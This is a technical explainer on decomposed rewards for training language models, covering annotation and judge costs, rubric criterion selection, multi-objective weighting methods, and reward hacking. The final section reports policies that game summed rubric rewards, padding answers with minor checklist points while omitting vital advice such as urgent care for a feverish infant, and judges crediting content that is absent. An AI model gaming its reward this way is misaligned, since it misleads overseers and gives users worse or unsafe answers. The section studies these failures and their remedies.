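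Each trial takes more compute when the policy is larger. Weng and colleagues trained policies of 4 to 30 billion parameters in their four main runs, which took between 672 and 1,728 H800 GPU-hours each, not counting the judge. Thirty-six trials at 672 GPU-hours each would take about 24,000 GPU-hours, and Weng and colleagues did not attempt such a search. They gave the rubric score and the code checks equal weight and steadily reduced the weight of the overall score to zero during training, but did not compare this schedule with any other. Some methods can produce policies for many weight settings without a separate run for each.

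### What the annotators cost

Marking errors and comparing answers each took a worker about six minutes per question. Wu and colleagues paid $1.50 per question for either task, plus $0.30 if there were three or more passages to read. Pay averaged $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour. On this evidence, fine-grained feedback costs no more to collect than ordinary preferences.

The equal cost depends on how much work each task involved. Workers giving fine-grained feedback marked and corrected one answer, while workers giving preferences compared every pair among four answers to the same question, which makes six comparisons at about a minute each. A developer who asked for only one comparison per question would presumably pay much less, though the reward model would have fewer pairs to learn from.

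The six comparisons also contain less information than six comparisons of unrelated answers, because if a worker's judgements are consistent, ranking the four answers determines all six. About one pair in eight ended in a tie, and the researchers discarded those. The preferences therefore gave the reward model less information than the number of pairs suggests, although a smaller set might have cost less to collect.

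The price per question doesn't include all the work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the error types and the density for each takes considerable manual effort, and that another task may need different ones. By contrast, annotators can be asked to pick the better of two answers for almost any task. Aspect reward models may also need more upkeep, because a developer with three has to check each one. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy's responses change as it improves, so a reward model may need new labels and retraining to stay accurate.

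Detailed feedback can take a lot of compute even when automatic labels replace human ones. Liu and colleagues report that generating the training data for HRM, a reward model that scores separate steps of mathematical reasoning, took about 2,457 A100 GPU-hours, some 20 times as many as training the model itself. The researchers had to sample many continuations from intermediate steps to find out which steps led to correct answers. Judging whether a sentence is relevant doesn't require that kind of search, so HRM's figure is a high example for detailed labels rather than a typical one.

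### When a judge does the scoring

A scalar reward model reads a response and outputs a number. A judge, which is a generative model, has to write its verdict, often after some reasoning. Liu and colleagues collected comparisons of the two from several papers:

| Comparison | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per 1,000 samples, public data | 18.7 seconds | 92.5 seconds | 5 |
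| Time per 1,000 samples, industrial data | 21.3 seconds | 106.1 seconds | 5 |
| Time per task, with long reasoning | under 0.1 seconds | over 10 seconds | over 100 |
| Output tokens per verdict, two benchmarks | 1 | about 900 and 1,100 | about 900 and 1,100 |

The last row counts tokens instead of time, which exaggerates the difference in speed because both kinds of model also have to read the response. Most of the variation between the other rows probably comes from how much the judge writes. A judge that answers with one word can be much faster than one that reasons for a thousand tokens first.

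Weng and colleagues measured how much longer a judge makes each training step. Their reward combines a rubric, an overall score and code checks, and they scored 512 responses per step. They compared it with a reward that uses programs to check fixed rules and needs no model. In the table, "after generation" means the judge started only when the policy had finished writing. "During generation" means it scored finished responses while the policy was still writing others, which is called asynchronous scoring.

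| Reward | Generation and scoring | Rest of the step | Total | Increase | GPU-hours per step, including the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after generation | 156 s + 247 s | 160 s | 563 s | 79.9% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, during generation | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43.5% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, during generation | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 7.7% | 3.0 |

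The 7.7% overhead leaves out the judge's hardware. Weng and colleagues trained the policy on 16 GPUs and ran the judge on another 16, and they say that they measured elapsed time, not total computation. The last column is an estimate that counts both sets of GPUs for the whole step. On that basis, even the fastest judge more than doubled the GPU time. The true figure would be lower if other training runs used the judge's GPUs during idle time.

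The faster judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was also less accurate. With the full reward, it scored 78.1% on RewardBench 2, seven points below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A developer who switches judges to save time may therefore get a worse training signal, but the timing test did not compare the policies trained with each judge.

These percentages measure the overhead of replacing programs with a judge, not of splitting a reward, because the baseline has no learned reward. A judge that gave each response one overall mark would also have to read all 512 responses, so some of the 247 seconds would remain. To find out how much time the rubric adds, one would have to time the same judge with and without it.

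Writing the rubrics also takes time and compute, but a developer does it only once for each prompt. Weng and colleagues used GPT-5, which wrote rubrics for 1,865 prompts in about 10 minutes. The open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B took about six hours on 16 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, for the same prompts. At that rate, rubrics for the 13,000 training prompts would take almost 670 GPU-hours, about as many as the least demanding of the four training runs. The researchers did not repeat their training with the open model's rubrics, partly because of the expense.

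### How requests grow with the number of criteria

A judge that checks criteria one at a time has to reread the prompt and the response for each one. The number of requests per training step is the number of responses times the number of criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed measurements from experiments in which Qwen3.5-4B wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step and GPT-5.5 judged every criterion separately.

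On medical questions, the 256 responses required an average of 7,716 requests, or about 30 per response. The judge replied to each request with a single word, so nearly all the computation went into reading the input. One step used about 11 million input tokens, and 100 steps would use more than a billion. Three aspect reward models like those of Wu and colleagues would need only 768 passes for the same number of responses, each through a far smaller model. If the judge instead applied each of 30 criteria to each of 20 sentences, a single response would need 600 requests.

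Judging took 64% of a typical medical step (1,451 of 2,274 seconds), and generation took 460 seconds. Judging took the same share of the time on science questions. Part of the delay came from the setup, which allowed only eight requests at a time. Running more requests in parallel would shorten the step, if the provider's rate limits allowed it, but would not reduce the token cost.

Much of this judging had no effect on training. Depending on the policy and dataset, between 52% and 81% of the criteria received the same verdict for every response to a prompt. In an ordinary weighted sum, such a criterion cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. It is hard to know in advance which criteria those will be.

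Giving the judge the whole rubric at once saves requests, but its verdict on one criterion may influence the others. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring everything with a scalar model, which takes less compute, and sending only uncertain or important cases to the judge. This works well for filtering data. In GRPO, though, two different scorers could end up rating responses in the same group, and a difference between the scorers could look like a difference in quality.

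### Choosing which criteria to judge

Yazdani and colleagues reduce the number of criteria with a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT), from September 2026. It borrows from adaptive school tests, which choose each question according to how the pupil has done so far. The method treats a response as the pupil and each criterion as a question with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which describes how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

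$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the verdicts, given a prior assumption that most responses are near average quality. This replaces the weighted sum, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can receive different rewards.

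The same model can estimate how much a verdict would reveal before the judge gives it. The measure is the Fisher information:

$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\, \frac{\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,\big(1 - \Phi(u)\big)}, \qquad u = a_j (z - b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. Suppose the policy's answers about autumn leaves explain the loss of chlorophyll 98% of the time and the red leaves half the time, and both criteria have a discrimination of 1. The information is 0.12 for chlorophyll and 0.64 for the red leaves. A verdict on the red leaves is worth about five times as much, because the verdict on chlorophyll is almost certain beforehand.

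With a limited budget, the method works through the rubric as follows:

1. It adds up each unjudged criterion's information over all the responses to the prompt and picks the criterion with the highest total.
2. The judge checks that criterion for every response.
3. The method updates its estimate of each response's quality and returns to the first step, until it has used up the budget.

Yazdani and colleagues first tested how many criteria they could skip without changing the training signal much. On responses from trained policies, their method skipped 21.0% of criteria while its advantages kept a 95% correlation with those from the full rubric. Random selection could skip only 10.0%. A simpler version, which ranks the criteria once for a response of average quality, skipped 19.3%. On responses from untrained policies, the simpler version skipped slightly more than the full method, 19.6%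 against 18.5%. It can also send all its requests at once because it doesn't have to wait for earlier verdicts.

They then trained policies with different budgets. Each score below is the share of available rubric points that a policy earned, averaged over four datasets.

| Reward | Criteria judged | Judge requests per medical step | Rubric points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 70.0% |
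| Weighted sum | all | 7,716 | 73.8% |
| Weighted sum | half, at random | | 71.4% |
| RRT | all | 7,685 | 75.2% |
| RRT | 95%, by information | 7,447 | 75.1% |
| RRT | 80%, by information | 6,265 | 74.9% |
| RRT | half, by information | 3,916 | 73.9% |
| RRT | half, at random | | 73.2% |

With half the criteria, RRT matched the weighted sum with the full rubric and needed 49% fewer requests. But it lost 1.3 of the 5.2 points it had gained with full judging, and it matched the weighted sum only because its score with full judging was higher. Judging 80% of the criteria looks like the better trade-off, with 18% fewer requests and a loss of 0.3 points.

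Choosing criteria by information instead of at random gained only 0.7 points at half the budget. Each row comes from a single training run, so this difference could be due to chance. The higher starting score may also not carry over to other policies. With full judging on Qwen3.5-4B, the best version of RRT, which keeps updating the network during training, met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the weighted sum. On Qwen3.5-2B, RRT met 0.2 points fewer, and on Llama-3.1-8B only 0.1 more. The researchers trained with reduced budgets only on Qwen3.5-4B.

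Halving the number of criteria the judge checked shortened the median step by 23.5% on medical questions and 28.7% on science questions. But on science questions, the slowest 10% of steps each took more than 7,844 seconds, up from 3,169 seconds when the judge checked every criterion. The average saving may therefore be smaller than the median saving, or there may be none.

The method needs little computation. Updating the network takes about 2.8 seconds per step, and fitting it before training takes 0.9 to 7.6 GPU-hours, depending on the dataset and the size of the model that encodes the text. But the network has to learn from existing verdicts, and the number of requests per step doesn't include the work of obtaining them. A developer who needs only one short training run might save little.

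RRT also assumes that every criterion in a rubric measures the same underlying quality, so that a better response is more likely to meet each of them. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, however, longer answers gained on completeness and lost on relevance. If a rubric contains both, a verdict on completeness is a poor or even misleading guide to relevance, and skipping the relevance criteria could remove the check on padding. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities at once for such rubrics, but they have not tested how many requests that would save.

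## Must the model be retrained for each new set of weights?

Developers must choose how much each aspect counts in the weighted sum before training starts. Wu and colleagues had to train three policies to get short, medium and long answers. A user who wants a length in between needs another run, which takes about 30 GPU-hours even for a small model. Since 2023, researchers have tried averaging the parameters of policies trained for different aspects, replacing reinforcement learning with a kind of training that needs less compute, and combining models while they generate text.

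### The Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every aspect and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Starting from a policy on the front, a developer can raise the score on one aspect only by lowering the score on another.

In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the medium policy scored higher on both relevance and completeness than the policy trained on a holistic reward, so it dominates that policy on these measures. The short-answer policy was more relevant than the medium one but less complete, so neither dominates the other, and the choice depends on what the reader wants.

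Rame, Couairon and colleagues point out in *Rewarded soups* (2023) that the true front is unknown, because a better algorithm or starting model could always move it. Researchers therefore compare the fronts that different methods reach from the same starting model. A common measure is hypervolume, which for two aspects is the area between the front and a fixed reference point with low scores on both. A larger area means better or more varied trade-offs, but testing a method at more weight settings can also enlarge it.

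Retraining for every possible set of weights can still miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two aspects. None dominates another, but with weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy's weighted score is always 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. A user who wants the balanced policy therefore can't get it by choosing weights.

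### Averaging the parameters

Rame and colleagues train one policy per reward, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for all the parameters of the policy trained on reward $i$. The coefficients $\lambda_i$ can be the user's weights, or a developer can choose them by trying several values on validation prompts. Three aspects need three training runs, however many weight settings users ask for. The result is a single model, so it generates text at the normal speed.

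It's a little surprising that this works. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be useless. The method relies on a property called linear mode connectivity, which requires for every reward $k$ that

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The averaged policy scores at least as high on each aspect as the average of the separate policies' scores. This tends to hold when all the policies start from the same pretrained model and training keeps their parameters close together. It fails for networks trained from scratch.

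Rame and colleagues tested the method on summaries written by LLaMA-7B, with one reward for completeness and one for factuality. They compared averages of two policies with a set of policies that were each trained separately with their own reward weights. Their version of hypervolume measures the area a front leaves uncovered, so lower is better. Averaging needed only two training runs and did almost as well as the larger set, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

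Averaging can still miss the best compromise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example in which the model has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards are

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The best parameters are (1, 1) for $r_1$ and (3, −1) for $r_2$. If a user weights the rewards equally, averaging these parameters gives (2, 0), with a combined reward of −3.5. The best parameters for that weighting are (2, −0.6), with a combined reward of −2.6. They are closer to the optimum of $r_2$ because $r_2$ falls four times as steeply as $r_1$ when $y$ is wrong. Averaging the parameters ignores this difference.

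The remedy in Bone Soup is to train each policy on a mixture of the rewards. With mixtures of 60% and 40%, the two policies end up at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their average earns −2.601, almost the maximum. Mixing may also make training more stable. *Merge and Guide*, from the same group, reports question-answering runs in which a policy trained on factuality alone drifted from its starting point so fast that training stopped early. It ended up less factual than policies trained on a mixture.

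### Folding the weights into preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It takes the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

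The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. The policy's probabilities can then replace the reward model's scores.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* extends this to several rewards in a method called MODPO. One aspect $k$ must have pairwise comparisons, and ordinary reward models score the others. For a comparison in which people chose $y_c$ over $y_r$, let $d$ be the difference between the two responses in $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The loss is

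$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\,d - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \big(r_j(x,y_c) - r_j(x,y_r)\big)\Big]\right)$$

Suppose the comparisons judge overall quality, a reward model scores factuality, and both weights are 0.5. Before training, $d = 0$, and ordinary DPO has a loss of 0.69 on every pair. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher on factuality, the MODPO loss is 2.13, which pushes the policy strongly towards that answer. If the chosen answer scores 2 points lower, the loss is only 0.13, so the policy learns little from a preference for the less factual answer.

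The paper tested MODPO on QA-Feedback with LLaMA-7B, pairing the overall preferences with one of the three aspect reward models at a time. At a similar distance from the starting model, MODPO reached better trade-offs than reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. The gap was widest for relevance and factuality, whose +1 and −1 rewards may have made reinforcement learning noisier. But the reward models used in training also scored the test answers, and no person checked them. With a high weight on factuality or completeness, the policy sometimes just copied the passages.

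The MODPO abstract claims that the method produces a Pareto front with "three times less computational resources", but the measurements behind this are for training one model. On question answering, a MODPO run took 9.4 GPU-hours and a reinforcement learning run took 34.0. MODPO still needs a separate run for each new weight setting. Parameter averaging needs three reinforcement learning runs, which take 102 GPU-hours at that rate, about as much as 11 MODPO runs. It therefore takes less compute than MODPO if users want more than about ten settings of the three weights.

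MODPO also makes the rewards sparse. Its loss uses one number per response from each reward model, so a relevance model's scores for separate sub-sentences are added into a single total. The update then changes the probability of the whole response without regard to where the errors are. Policies trained with PPO and averaged later can still receive rewards at the end of each sub-sentence or sentence.

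### Combining models during generation

Instead of averaging parameters, a program can run all the policies and combine their predictions for each token. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, MOD, which adds up the models' logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities) using the user's weights. This amounts to

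$$\pi(y_t) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(y_t)^{w_i}$$

where $\pi_i(y_t)$ is the probability that the policy for aspect $i$ gives to the next token. Suppose a policy trained for relevance would end the answer at this point with probability 0.8, and one trained for completeness with probability 0.1. With equal weights, the combined probability of stopping is 0.40. A relevance weight of 0.75 raises it to 0.62. The change takes effect at once, without any training.

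The formula follows from the same description of the ideal policy that DPO uses. If each $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$ and the weights add up to 1, the product is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta}$, which is the ideal policy for the weighted sum. But this holds for probabilities of whole responses, while a language model chooses one token at a time. The paper lists this mismatch as a possible cause of worse text. A more immediate drawback is that three aspects require three models in memory and three passes for every token, which slows generation.

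### Merge and Guide

*Merge and Guide* averages parameters first and then adjusts the averaged model's predictions during generation. The averaging stage is Bone Soup:

1. The developer trains one policy per aspect with PPO. Each policy's reward gives its main aspect a weight of $b$, between 0.5 and 1, and divides the rest equally among the others.
2. The user supplies a weight $\mu_i$ for each aspect, and the program solves a small system of linear equations for the coefficients $\lambda_i$. With three aspects and $b = 0.6$, the solution is $\lambda_i = (\mu_i - 0.2)/0.4$. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give coefficients of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.
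3. The program averages the policies with these coefficients, and then moves the result 10% to 50% further from the starting model, in the direction that training had already taken it.

A coefficient can be negative. If the user gives completeness a weight of 0.1, the policy trained mainly for completeness gets a coefficient of −0.25, which moves the averaged model away from that policy.

The second stage adds a guidance model, which estimates how good the finished response will be for each possible next token. The paper tries two kinds. An explicit value model is a separate network that predicts the final reward, much as PPO's value model does. An implicit value model uses $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the log-ratio between a trained policy and the starting model, and so needs no further training. In either case, the program merges the guidance models for the different aspects into one and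 chooses the token that maximises

$$\pi_{\text{merged}}(y_t)\; e^{\gamma V(y_t)}$$

where $V(y_t)$ is the guidance model's value for the token and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 0.2 and 0.7, then with $\gamma = 1$ they score 0.73 and 0.81, and the program picks the less probable one.

Guidance can only choose among tokens to which the underlying model already assigns a reasonable probability. When the researchers guided one fixed model towards different trade-offs, the results stayed close together however strong the guidance was, so they build a new averaged model for each set of weights.

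### Results on long-form question answering

On question answering, the paper tests only the averaging stage. It uses T5-large and the three aspect reward models of Wu and colleagues, and places the rewards as in the original experiment. The table gives the hypervolume for each pair of aspects; a higher value is better. The range for Bone Soup covers three versions with different values of $b$.

| Aspects | Reinforcement learning on weighted sums | Rewarded soups | Bone Soup |
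|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality and relevance | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19–0.21 |

Bone Soup improved on rewarded soups clearly for two of the pairs and slightly for the third. The column for weighted sums is much less informative, because those fronts contain only two or three policies, while the others contain nine to eleven. The plotted fronts make a fairer comparison. According to the paper, Bone Soup came close to the separately trained policies on factuality and relevance, and did better on the other two pairs. With all three aspects at once, Bone Soup dominated the separately trained policies, which in turn dominated rewarded soups.

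In principle, no averaged policy should beat one trained successfully on exactly the weights the user wants. Bone Soup may have done so because the separate runs went badly, or because the extra push away from the starting model raised its rewards beyond what the KL penalty allowed the others. Rewarded soups doesn't include that push in its original form, so the push may also explain some of Bone Soup's lead over it. The scores also come from the reward models used in training. As a check, Xie and colleagues had a GPT model assess factuality and relevance. It also favoured Bone Soup over rewarded soups, but they had no human judges.

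### What guidance adds and what it costs

The tests of guidance used Llama 2 7B on two other tasks, with replies of at most 128 tokens and summaries of at most 48. The table again shows hypervolume, which can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Helpful and harmless replies | Helpful and humorous replies | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 4.74 | 6.79 | 1.98 |
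| Reinforcement learning on weighted sums | 5.84 | 8.39 | 2.03 |
| MOD | 6.22 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.05 | 8.54 | 2.05 |
| Bone Soup | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
| Bone Soup with merged explicit guidance | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |
| Bone Soup with merged implicit guidance | 7.17 | 9.65 | 2.72 |

Most of the improvement over rewarded soups came from the averaging stage. Guidance usually added a little more, but the explicit version made the summaries slightly worse. MODPO's low figures seem to contradict its own paper, where it beat reinforcement learning. The table somewhat understates MODPO's performance, because its fronts here had only three to five policies, while those of most other methods had about ten.

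Averaged policies add no computation at generation time, whereas guidance slows down every token. The next table shows the number of passes through a model per generated token with three aspects.

| Method | Training for a new set of weights | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on weighted sums | One full run | 1 |
| MODPO | One cheaper run | 1 |
| Rewarded soups or Bone Soup | None | 1 |
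| MOD | None | 3 |
| Merged explicit guidance | None | 2 |
| Merged implicit guidance | None | 3 |
| Separate explicit guidance models | None | 4 |
| Separate implicit guidance models | None | 7 |

Merging the guidance models saves a lot of time, and it lowered the hypervolume by at most 8% compared with running them separately. Training each explicit value model takes about 22 GPU-hours, and these models lose the density of the original rewards because they learn from one score for the whole response. A search that keeps several candidate continuations instead of always taking the best next token raised the hypervolume on summaries by a further 9.6%, but nearly doubled the generation time.

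Averaging is less convenient when many people use a system at once, because each set of weights produces a different model that the server must either store or build on request. MOD needs more computation per token, but it can serve everyone with the same three models, changing only the weights in the formula for each user.

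## How do models exploit decomposed rewards?

Whatever weights a developer chooses, a policy may find ways to raise the weighted sum without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Adding separate scores together encourages one form of it, in which a response misses what matters most but makes up the points on other rewards.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever. At that age a fever can mean a serious infection, so the vital criterion, with a weight of 1.0, is that the answer tells the parent to get medical care immediately. Four minor criteria, with a weight of 0.3 each, ask for advice on taking a temperature, feeding, clothing and keeping a record of symptoms. An answer that only sends the parent to hospital and one that covers only the four minor points then earn

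$$\frac{1.0}{2.2} = 0.45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4 \times 0.3}{2.2} = 0.55$$

An answer that meets all five criteria earns 1, but training favours the easiest improvement. Suppose the policy gives the vital advice in 40% of its answers, and more training could raise that only to 45%, because recognising an emergency takes medical judgement. The same training could raise each of the four minor criteria from 30% to 80%, because anyone can mention feeding. Before dividing by the total weight, the first improvement adds 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05 points per answer and the second adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. Even if the developer tripled the weight of the vital criterion, the minor ones would still add four times as much. In a rubric with thirty criteria of equal weight, leaving out the vital advice lowers the reward by only about 3%.

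### A higher score and a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions in this way. Each question had a rubric of roughly 30 criteria. A judge checked them one by one, and GRPO maximised the weighted sum. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the model on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

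With training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two judges working without a rubric also preferred the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 136 of 300 pairs and the trained policy in 71, with no clear winner in the rest. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model by 229 to 16.

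The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward, which runs from 0 to 100, changed. Naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it.

They then changed one part of the training at a time. In one test, a language model sorted the criteria into two to five groups, and a response earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in the group. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Neither test changed the wording of the criteria. The paper's method, ProRubric, also groups the criteria, but rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failing it, such as delaying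 urgent care. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL weight of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
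| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third, and judging the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did nothing, as the arithmetic about the baby would suggest. (That test also removed the credit for formatting and duplicate criteria.)

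Grouping helps because it changes what each improvement is worth. If the response meets the criteria independently of one another, with probabilities $p_j$, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_g}{W} \prod_{j \in g,\; j \ne i} p_j$$

where $W_g$ is the weight of the group $g$ that contains criterion $i$, and $W$ is the total weight. Put all five criteria about the baby in one group, and suppose the policy meets the vital one 40% of the time and each minor one 90% of the time. Improving the vital criterion is then worth 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 times, as much as improving a minor one by the same amount.

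Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, which the researchers take as evidence that length is not the cause. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, since the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But the grouped policy wrote longer answers than the length-limited one and scored almost eight points higher, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but cut the coverage gain from 5.5 points to 1.8. A weaker penalty combined with ProRubric gave scores of 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, which looks like a better compromise than either remedy alone.

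How much each remedy recovered depends on the judge. Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, the loss was only 8.2 points, and judging the whole list recovered almost all of it. Under GPT-5.6-luna, the loss was 19.3 points, and judging the whole list recovered 37% of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians nearly as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's agreement score), but does worse on the criteria about how complex a response should be (0.45 against 0.57). The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

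### What this implies for decomposition

The policy did better on both measures when the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score than when the judge scored the same criteria separately and a formula added them up. In this experiment, the rubric was useful as a description of a good answer, but splitting the score did harm. This is a serious objection to adding up long checklists. It applies less to the method of Wu and colleagues, which uses three broad aspects and places rewards within the text, whereas both versions here gave each response a single number at the end.

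Separate scores make differences between answers easier to detect. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one pass-or-fail description, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of GRPO's groups, so those groups provided no training signal. Coverage dropped to 33.5, although appropriateness was 36.9, as high as when the criteria were split into several groups.

None of the ways of combining the verdicts restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Supervised training on example answers from the same collection of rubrics did better than all of them, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points.

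The effect also depends on what the criteria require. The researchers repeated the experiment in other fields, using four general criteria to measure appropriateness. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, judging the whole list or grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The science criteria require substantive work, such as deriving an energy from a conservation law, so merely naming a concept seldom increases the reward. The policy has to add real material, but the summed reward keeps rising even when the response contains more of it than the reader needs.

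Even in medicine, adding one criterion to the ordinary sum helped almost as much as grouping did. The criterion required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The researchers left it out of ProRubric because it is close to what the appropriateness test measures. It also carried at least a fifth as much weight as all the other criteria together.

That result partly supports an earlier explanation. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had also found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy while judges without one preferred the untrained model. They attributed this to what the rubrics left out. Their policies gained mainly on completeness and became less accurate, concise and relevant. The two explanations are compatible, because a policy loses no reward for padding if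 no criterion mentions it, and if the reward is a sum, padding can make up for a more important omission.

### Credit for missing content

Compensation is possible even if the judge is right about every criterion, but the judge often gets some wrong. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines vary between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit.

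To measure this, they took 1,000 responses that had passed a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. In one copy, GPT-5.5 removed everything the criterion required but kept the general statements, and in the other it did the reverse. The table shows how often a judge that had credited the original also credited the copy.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
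|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some of these responses may have kept traces of the required content, and both judges are small models. Even so, the test suggests that much of the credit didn't depend on that content.

One wrong verdict from a judge can make GRPO reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose four answers earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.2 of the third answer's reward comes from a wrong verdict. The group mean is 0.55, so the third answer's advantage, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, is 0.45, and the answer becomes more likely. With the error corrected, its reward is 0.4, the mean is 0.50 and its advantage is −0.82. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with each of the two judges, the training reward rose while the policy's scores from three stronger judges fell.

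Their remedy makes the judge give three scores for each criterion, all between 0 and 1, and uses the lowest:

$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{satisfied}},\; u_{\text{present}},\; u_{\text{supported}})$$

The first score measures whether the response meets the requirement, the second whether it contains the required information or action, and the third whether the evidence supports it. If the judge gives the reply about the stent 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the reply earns 0.1, the lowest of the three. MetaRubric also rewrites vague criteria and adjusts their weights during training. On most tasks, it adds a reward for answers that a small model can use to answer factual questions.

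On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, MetaRubric was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary GRPO with three policies. Much of that gain may not come from the better reward, because MetaRubric beat the best of the other GRPO variants by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. In two ablations on other medical benchmarks, removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 and 2.6 points. Each configuration had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

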